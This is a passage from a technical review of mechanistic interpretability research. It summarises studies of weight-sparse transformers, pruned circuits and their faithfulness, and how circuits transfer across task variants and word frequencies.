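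3. They then look for the value of k at which the circuit just reaches a target loss.
4. They rescale and shift the circuit's final logits, because pruned models are often too sure or too unsure of their answers. The team says it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

For each combination of model and task, they repeat the search 256 times with different settings.

The target loss is 0.15. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. A model that gave each of two answers 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

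A circuit that reaches the target is sufficient for the task, at least when everything else is held at its average. To test whether it is also necessary, the team ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed, so the rest of the model cannot easily do the task without them.

Using mean ablation rather than activation patching affects which parts of a circuit are found. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Patching activations between them would leave the name unchanged and so miss the part of the circuit that copies the name forward. Early in the project, the team found that patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

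### Circuit size, width and sparsity

The main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model that predict Python code about equally well, so a difference in circuit size can't come from the sparse model being worse at Python. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model spreads the same number of connections across more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

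The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues plotted average circuit sizes ranging from roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. A circuit with 4,000 edges is too large to take in at a glance, and even 500 edges is a lot. The circuits the paper describes in detail are far smaller.

### Three circuits read by hand

The team interpreted circuits for three tasks in two models, choosing them because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing unneeded nodes that the pruning had left behind.

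The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one MLP neuron responds to double quotes and another to single quotes. Together they write to two channels. The first is positive after either kind of quote, which marks that a string has opened. The second indicates the type of quote, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. There, a positive value raises the score of a double quote and a negative value raises the score of a single quote.

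Some of this description also holds outside the task. The head appears to look for quotes in the same way whatever the current token is. When the researchers forced it to do so on all the training text, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they disabled that part of the head. Across the training text, one node in the circuit was active almost only inside strings, though the researchers say they picked it as a good example and that others are less tidy.

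The bracket-counting circuit is more complicated. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two, and it does this as follows:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket, its starting vector, sets off a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the whole context, and it serves as a measure of nesting depth.
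3. A head in layer 4 turns this measure into a yes-or-no answer. By default its attention goes to a "sink", a built-in alternative to the tokens, and only a high enough depth value draws the attention away. The head then raises the score of the double bracket.

An average is a poor way to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one otherwise. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly close only one bracket. If a comment before the flat list contains an extra opening bracket, the average rises to 0.2 and the model would wrongly close two.

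Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked on the whole model as well as the pruned circuit. On lists of up to about 70 elements, the failures matched the decline in the depth measure. This is good evidence that the full model takes an average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, although other methods of counting could also break down over long distances.

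The description of this circuit is simplified. The team left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which appeared to repeat or amplify what other parts did, and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. To check that the layer-3 channels were redundant, they replaced the channels' contribution to the depth measure with a multiple of layer 2's. This did about a sixth as much damage as deleting the contribution.

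For the third circuit, the team chose the easier version of the set-or-string task, in which the variable is always called `current`. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type. The team is less sure of this account than of the other two and calls the circuit only partly disentangled.

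The researchers also asked whether they could have found these circuits without a task. In principle, someone could start from a node whose meaning is known and follow its edges. The main parts of the quote circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9, so a patient reader might manage to trace it. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The variable circuit has 100 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket or variable circuit without prompts from the task. If they are right, researchers would mostly find circuits for behaviours they had already thought of, even in a model built to be readable.

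### What the average leaves out

The paper summarises circuit size with the geometric mean: multiply the 20 sizes together and take the 20th root. This is a reasonable choice when sizes differ by factors of ten or more, because a single huge circuit would dominate an ordinary average. But it also means that a single huge circuit barely shows. If 19 circuits have 10 edges each and one has 10,000, the geometric mean is

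(10^19 × 10,000)^(1/20) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

The arithmetic mean is about 510. If the large circuit grew to 100,000 edges, the geometric mean would rise only to about 16. From either figure, a reader would assume all 20 tasks had circuits small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

An average reduction hides variation in the same way. The geometric mean reduction would be 16-fold whether circuits were 16 times smaller on all 20 tasks or 256 times smaller on ten and no smaller on the other ten. These extremes are invented, but such variation matters for task coverage because the worst cases show where a method stops working. Reporting the circuit size for each task, or at least the largest size, would solve the problem.

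A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues report that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less so than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, so knowing when they are active isn't enough. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time.

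### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but the team concludes that weight-sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

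The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still included this limit when the team presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The lead author, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as leogao (2025), thinks it unlikely that anyone will train frontier models this way. The goal is instead to fully interpret one moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. Researchers might then learn from it what to look for in larger models. The paper also includes early results on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one.

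Harder tasks are a separate problem. In a reply to the post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper's twenty tasks, all two-choice questions about Python, can't settle this. Gao and colleagues expect that, even if all goes well, circuits for complex behaviour would be so large that people would need automated help to read them. If it doesn't go well, capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

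### A replication on three language tasks

All of these results depend on pruned circuits reflecting what the full model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. If two values of a node mean the same thing under an explanation, swapping one for the other should not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the explanation, it should be able to take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting performance. In early experiments, the team found this much harder to satisfy than holding the node at its average.

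In February 2026 another researcher posted a replication that used three new tasks and new models trained on simple English stories. The first task is to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she". The second, a simplified form of IOI, is to complete a sentence such as "when Leo fell, Mia helped" with "him" or "her", whichever matches the first name. The third is to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

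The main finding held up on the first two tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher checked them and found several signs that they did not match what the models were doing.

In one test, the researcher changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The rule makes no sense, so no model had learned it, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a mechanism the model had learned.

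This is less surprising given that there are about 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. Pruning searches through such combinations for one with the right output, so it is itself a form of training. Earlier work on images found that switching off the right parts of a network with random weights could make it perform well.

Some parts also changed their role after pruning. One node in an IOI circuit was active on female names in the pruned model but on male names in the full model. In a punctuation circuit, a node distinguished questions from other sentences after pruning, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head attended to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned one. The pruned head still worked because its only remaining channels responded to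 names.

The deletion test doesn't catch this kind of error. It can show that a node is necessary to the model, but the node may do something different in the full model than in the circuit.

For the simplified IOI task, the researcher also tested transfer to new sentences. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the answer by matching the gender of the first name or by a shortcut, taking the opposite gender of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender, as in "when Leo fell, Peter helped". The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The researcher pruned it 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss of 0.15. Many of them gave the right answer almost no probability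 on same-gender prompts, because pruning had found the shortcut and missed the model's real method.

Normalisation may explain part of this. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, and a few nodes that contribute little in the full model can determine the output. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This also improved transfer to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one, so the correction isn't a full solution.

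The replication's author blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. A difference in method also limits how far the results apply to OpenAI's circuits. The replication used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas the original study used mean ablation. The author suspects in hindsight that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it would have required around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

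The bracket circuit predicted failures in the full model, which is evidence that pruning alone could not have provided. The paper reports no such hand analysis for the other 17 tasks. For them, the evidence is a small average circuit size, a loss below the target and the deletion test. A researcher could get the first two even for a nonsensical task. Nobody yet knows whether sparse circuits would still be 16 times smaller if the pruning method also had to preserve what each part does.

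### Widening the tasks in Lean

The Python tasks use short, regular snippets of code. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested what happens when the same tasks come in more varied forms. Their models write proof steps in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule of logic, such as proving "p and q" from a proof of p and a proof of q. The other five combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from the same two proofs. The models have about 416 million parameters, and 0% to 90% of their weights are zero, so even the sparsest is much denser than OpenAI's.

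Sheng and Fu then widened the training data without changing the rules. They added irrelevant premises, longer names, and prompts that put the goal first. In a second version, they also added compact and relabelled formats. Accuracy after ordinary training fell, especially for the model with 75% of its weights at zero. Across all sparsity levels, accuracy on the combined tasks was 44% with the first version and 47% with the second. Further training by reinforcement learning raised these figures to 68% and 78%. Since the logic was the same throughout, good results on one format did not reliably predict good results on others.

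Sheng and Fu also tested whether the circuits for simple tasks are enough to explain tasks that combine them. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they removed the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its component rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed above 99%. So a researcher who had fully explained "and" and "or" separately would still have missed parts that the model needs to use them together. This limits what researchers can learn from a suite of simple tasks, because much of what people want from a language model combines simpler skills.

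Sheng and Fu's comparison of dense and sparse models shows that the way ties are broken can make two models appear to use largely the same attention heads. For each circuit, they listed the ten heads with the most connections, and measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. On prompts that both the dense and the 75%-sparse model solved, the overlap was 0.67 when the software broke ties in numerical order, but 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke them at random. Many heads had tied scores, so taking them in numerical order tended to pick the same head numbers in both models.

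A second measure, which grouped connections by layer and component type, gave an overlap of 0.16, about what random selection would produce. A circuit from a sparse model therefore can't simply stand in for the corresponding circuit in a dense one. The two models may still reason similarly, since in one case that Sheng and Fu traced in detail, both followed the same broad route through different components. Sheng and Fu recommend that studies report how they broke ties and how much overlap would be expected by chance.

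### A testbed with sparse activity

Another way to make a model readable is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models this way on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. At every token, only the eight most active neurons in a layer have any effect, so each neuron has to specialise.

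To test whether the neurons are interpretable, the team drew 100 at random, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's choice of good examples. A language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 other texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for chance.

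As in OpenAI's models, extra width can make up for sparsity. The team fitted the loss of all 35 models with the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the MLP about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The fit covers only five-layer models trained on children's stories, so it gives little basis for predicting the cost at the scale of a frontier model.

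The circuits are even smaller than those for the Python tasks, but they explain less. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to recover 95% of the probability that the model gave to "eat". Disabling those 11 cut the probability to a fifth. The team repeated the search on 15 more prompts and reached 95% on 14 of them, with a median of 12 neurons. Each of these circuits covers one prompt, whereas OpenAI's had to work on every prompt in a task. Korznikov and colleagues also chose prompts on which the model gave the next word a probability of at least 80%, and they left all the attention heads running. Because they searched for whichever neurons restored the right word, their method could have the same problem as pruning.

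The model is mainly useful for testing other methods, because researchers know exactly which neurons contribute to each output. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one MLP to see whether it would recover the contributions of the real neurons. They compared it with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. The autoencoder scored low even though the MLP's output was a sum of eight items from a fixed list, as the method assumes. This is a reason for caution about features found in ordinary models, where researchers have no known answer to check them against.

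The team also trained a dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined the functions of roughly 150 sparse neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. One dense neuron responded to body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. But this model's concepts are things like loud noises, planning verbs and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues say that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or broad knowledge of the world, so their testbed can't show how well any of these methods would handle them.

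## Changing the inputs within a single task

Researchers can test how much of a task a circuit covers by keeping the task the same and changing the prompts. If the full model still gives the right answers but the circuit on its own doesn't, the circuit covers only part of the task it is named after. Searching on different prompts can also produce different circuits. Researchers then need further tests to tell whether the model works differently on those prompts or the search has found several versions of one computation.

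### Ordinary prompts on which published circuits fail

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. They tested three published circuits: IOI, greater-than, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they ran the circuit on all one million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, with resample ablation of everything outside the circuit.

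They measured KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ more. If the model gives one token a probability near 100%, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.7% (e^−5). The IOI circuit's divergence averaged 5.15 and was highest, at 14.64, on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model strongly favoured "Tiffany", while the circuit ranked "them" highest.

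Six of the ten worst IOI cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But the other four involve a basketball, and in all ten the right answer is a woman's name while the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender could be the explanation instead. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called `file`, and the circuit tended to output `file` even though the real prompt had no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did better, matching the model's top choice in all ten of its worst cases.

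The circuits look worse by these averages than they did in the original studies, where each corrupted IOI prompt kept the real prompt's place and object. With that pairing, the IOI average falls from 5.15 to 0.59 and the greater-than average from 2.09 to 0.08. But the published explanation of IOI gives places and objects no role, so scrambling them shouldn't matter if the explanation is complete. Even with the original pairing, the worst IOI case is more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

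Researchers can draw prompts from a template at random, so the earlier calculation for random tasks applies. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of the template's prompts are worse than the worst of 59 sampled prompts. A close estimate of the 99.9th percentile, at 99.9% confidence, takes about 31,000 prompts. Running that many takes little compute, but the guarantee covers only prompts from the template. The IOI dataset in this test had eight objects, so the results don't show what the circuit would do with a ninth.

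*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three formal tests that a good circuit should pass:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge significantly changes the circuit's performance. For comparison, the test uses "inflated" circuits with extra edges added.

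These tests are deliberately strict. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work and the adversarial study as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

A circuit can also be unfaithful by performing better than the full model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts that should make it fail. Wang and colleagues had tried prompts of this kind only on the full model. In one variant, an added sentence such as "Mary was happy" makes both names occur twice. In a second, the correct name occurs three times and the incorrect one twice.

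| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions make the full model less sure of the answer but hardly affect the circuit, because the test prevents the circuit from detecting the added repetition. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second mention of the wrong name. This loses little on the original prompts, where no other name is repeated. On the new prompts, the second "Mary" should activate the same heads, but the test has ablated that path. The circuit can therefore detect only the repetition of the wrong name, and it always discards that name. In the full model, by contrast, one of the S-Inhibition heads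 divides its attention between the two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject.

They then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits used all the same heads as the original and shared 92% and 85% of their edges with it. The added edges came from the extra mentions of the right name. The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for the heads. But the original circuit lacks the edges that make GPT-2 Small do worse on these prompts, so it can't explain the drop in performance.

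### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by writing 32 variants of four tasks and trying them on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they left out the tasks it couldn't do. Two of the tasks are IOI and addition. The other two are sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names, and entity binding, where it reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains.

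The variants change the number of people or objects, the wording or order of the prompt, or the kind of label, for instance "Person X" instead of a name. The researchers compared only variants that differ in one of these respects. For each variant they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on 200 other prompts. To see whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they calculated

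shortfall = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits and D_j is the test set of variant j. The shortfall is how much worse the borrowed circuit does than the one found on j itself. It counts as a failure if it exceeds a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by resampling the test prompts 2,000 times. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
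|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. However, 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, so this fraction mostly reflects that task.

The clearest example comes from Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one box. When the question is about the eighth object, the circuit found on eighth-object questions has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on first-object questions has 0.27. A researcher who had asked only about the first object would therefore have missed most of what the model does for the last one. The decline is abrupt, since the first-object circuit still scores 0.68 on questions about the seventh object. All three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions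 involve the eighth position, which suggests that the model treats the end of the list differently.

In the other direction, the eighth-object circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first object, where the first-object circuit scores 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer because the rule only fails circuits that score too low. But a score of 1.22 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. By the same rule, the IOI circuit's score of 2.59 on Nainani and colleagues' prompts would be a success. The count of pairs that transfer both ways may therefore be too high.

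The count of failures may be too high, partly because it includes tiny shortfalls. The noise floors for addition are only 1 to 3 points, and no borrowed addition circuit fell more than about 3 points short. The noise floor also accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the circuit search. On GPT-2 Small, a circuit found on IOI sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52 on them. Some of the differences between variants therefore probably come from the search.

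The seven pairs of circuits that fail on each other's prompts are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three are from entity binding, and three are from the change from names to letters in IOI, one in each model. The seventh consists of the IOI circuits for three people and for an added filler sentence in Llama-3.1-8B. A few of the shortfalls in these seven pairs are barely above the noise floor.

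### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

To see what the usual search does with two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for addition and entity binding are useless on each other's task, but a circuit found on a half-and-half mixture works on both:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
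|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the search had combined parts of two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not show this. The same happened in all ten mixtures the team tried with its main search method and in seven of nine with a cruder method. In one of the two exceptions, the circuit covered addition but little of entity binding.

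A circuit found on an uneven mixture can still be faithful on the less common task. In GPT-2 Small, once IOI prompts made up 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI prompts alone. A mechanism that the model uses on only a few percent of prompts could be harder to recover, because the search averages its scores over the whole dataset.

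The team's remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, is to group the prompts before searching. Their version has five steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every edge contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total contribution, and mark each edge in the model as in or out.
3. Compress this list, which has up to about a million entries, into 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
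4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group, and test every resulting circuit on all the held-out prompts.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 Small, the method separated the two tasks perfectly, forming seven groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It was less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs of variants that fail in both directions, it mostly put the two variants into different groups, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced some such boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups within a task, because the automatic choice produced too many. Someone studying a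 new task wouldn't know that number and would still have to work out what each group has in common.

### Addition problems sorted by length

Researchers can also sort prompts by an obvious property, rather than by their circuits, and see whether the circuits change with it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) did this for addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters. Each of the two numbers has one to eight digits, which gives 64 combinations of lengths.

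Sun scores each edge by the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated, rather than deciding which edges belong to a circuit. To compare two problem types, Sun ranks the edges by their scores on each and calculates the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. A model is "circuit stable" on a task if this correlation, averaged over randomly chosen pairs of problem types, stays above a chosen value for every division of the task that is being considered.

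At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the 64 kinds fall into roughly five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. The number of families depends heavily on the threshold, rising from one at 0.4 to 64 as the threshold approaches 1. A separate method of mapping the similarities, which doesn't use the threshold, also showed distinct groups.

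The families correspond to differences in the model's accuracy. Swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, but it sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy was generally higher when the longer number came first. This is independent evidence that "addition" is more than one task for this model, since accuracy doesn't depend on how a circuit is defined.

Lower stability isn't always a bad sign. In logical expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", brackets don't affect the answer, yet adding them changed the edge rankings of the model phi-1.5 and cut its performance by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", where brackets can affect the answer, the rankings again changed but accuracy held steady. Sun also found that asking two larger models to reason step by step raised both accuracy and stability on questions about sports. That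 experiment grouped prompts at random, so the stability score measured variation between samples rather than between kinds of question.

### Circuits for common and rare words

All of this work treats differences between circuits as evidence of differences in mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that assumption with a task in which there was little reason to expect the mechanism to change. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It must then produce the target word. An attention head that finds the earlier sequence and copies the word that followed it can do this with any words.

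The team divided the vocabulary into four bands according to how often each word occurs in the training text, and took every word in a prompt from the same band. A fifth condition mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 93% of prompts correctly in every band, so differences between their circuits don't reflect failure on rare words.

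The circuits at first looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words, but circuits for common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words.

The researchers then looked at edges that appeared in the circuits of only one condition. If these edges were specialized for rare words, for example, adding them to the edges that all five conditions share should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, adding a condition's own edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so the benefit was 97% as large on the other conditions. In the smallest model, it was 81% as large. Adding random edges raised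 accuracy by at most 3 points.

Repeating the search on the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, although the three circuits performed equally well. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. The team uses the term phantom specialisation for this pattern, in which the circuits differ but apparently perform the same computation. This probably happens because the model has several routes for the same information, and small differences between prompts can decide which route ACDC keeps.

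In another test, the team copied the activity at the end of one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the model's output switched to the first prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The transplant worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the model's answer is largely settled. The test therefore shows that the answer is stored in a similar form across bands, but it is weaker evidence about how the model reached that answer. The same paper reports that models' predictions settle later for rare words than for common ones, so word frequency does affect the processing in some way.

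A smaller replication used subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" while a nearby noun suggests the wrong choice. Circuits again differed and transferred well. But the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently bigger, and in four of the five models transfer was better in the opposite direction from before. Circuit size therefore probably caused the uneven transfer in the copying task.

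### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether a test reveals differences between circuits depends on which parts of the model it leaves active. Suppose an attention head has edges to 100 later parts of the model, and the search selected three of those edges. An edge-level test keeps those three and ablates the other 97, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

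The 85-point gap mentioned earlier comes from this difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured it on the edges that all five conditions share, not on complete circuits. In the largest model, keeping only these shared edges gave an accuracy of about 12%. Also keeping every other edge from the same parts raised accuracy to about 97%, above the 88% average for complete circuits at edge level. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points.

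A source-level score can still support the claim that a set of heads is enough for the task, which is roughly how the original IOI study described its circuit. It can't show which connections matter, because two studies that find different edges from the same heads will get the same score.

### A positive control and its limits

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests couldn't have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked their tests by training ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from earlier in the prompt, as in the main experiment, or answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and disabling the MLPs did the reverse, so these six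 models clearly used different parts for the two rules.

The tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), versus 0.21 for circuits from different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method therefore does not treat every pair of circuits as equivalent. But the control separates attention from MLPs about as cleanly as a model can, and mechanisms in real models may share most of their parts.

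The main experiment could also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The team found a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to resample ablation, because it nearly vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for any advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, although the data were too noisy for it to reach significance. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

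The circuits also don't distinguish between positions in the prompt. If the model used the same edge for common and rare words but at different positions, both circuits would include it, and the test would count it as shared.

### Where the two studies disagree

Rai and colleagues conclude that one task can involve several mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that several circuits can reflect one mechanism. Both can be true, and much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in a fixed template, for tasks where it shouldn't matter which words appear. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the position of the answer and the kind of label, any of which could require different processing. On sequence completion, the task closest to copying, all nine of their pairs transferred both ways, so the two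 studies agree where their tasks are similar.

The measures also differ, since Rai and colleagues measured faithfulness and Bayat Makou and colleagues counted correct answers. A circuit that recovers only half the logit difference may still rank the right answer first on most prompts, so its accuracy can be high even when its faithfulness is low.

The main disagreement is about one-way transfer, which accounts for 86 of the 136 pairs. Rai and colleagues read it as a sign that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. But the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B also transferred much better in one direction, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. Size can't explain one-way transfer in Rai and colleagues' experiment, where every circuit in a given model has the same number of edges, but an unlucky circuit search could. Their overlap figures make this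 plausible, because circuits for different variants typically overlap almost as much as circuits for the same variant. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58, while the median was 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions overlap less, between 0.30 and 0.48, and some of their shortfalls are far too large to attribute to noise in the test prompts. Repeating the search several times for each variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for each band, would show how many of the one-way failures recur. The same check would help with Sun's five families of addition problems, which are based only on edge rankings, not on transfer between circuits.

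Two circuits with the same parts can work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues that traced IOI circuits for single prompts and found that they cluster by template. A Name Mover Head kept its role across templates but could carry entirely different internal signals, which a list of heads and edges would not have shown.

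## Comparing circuits across model sizes

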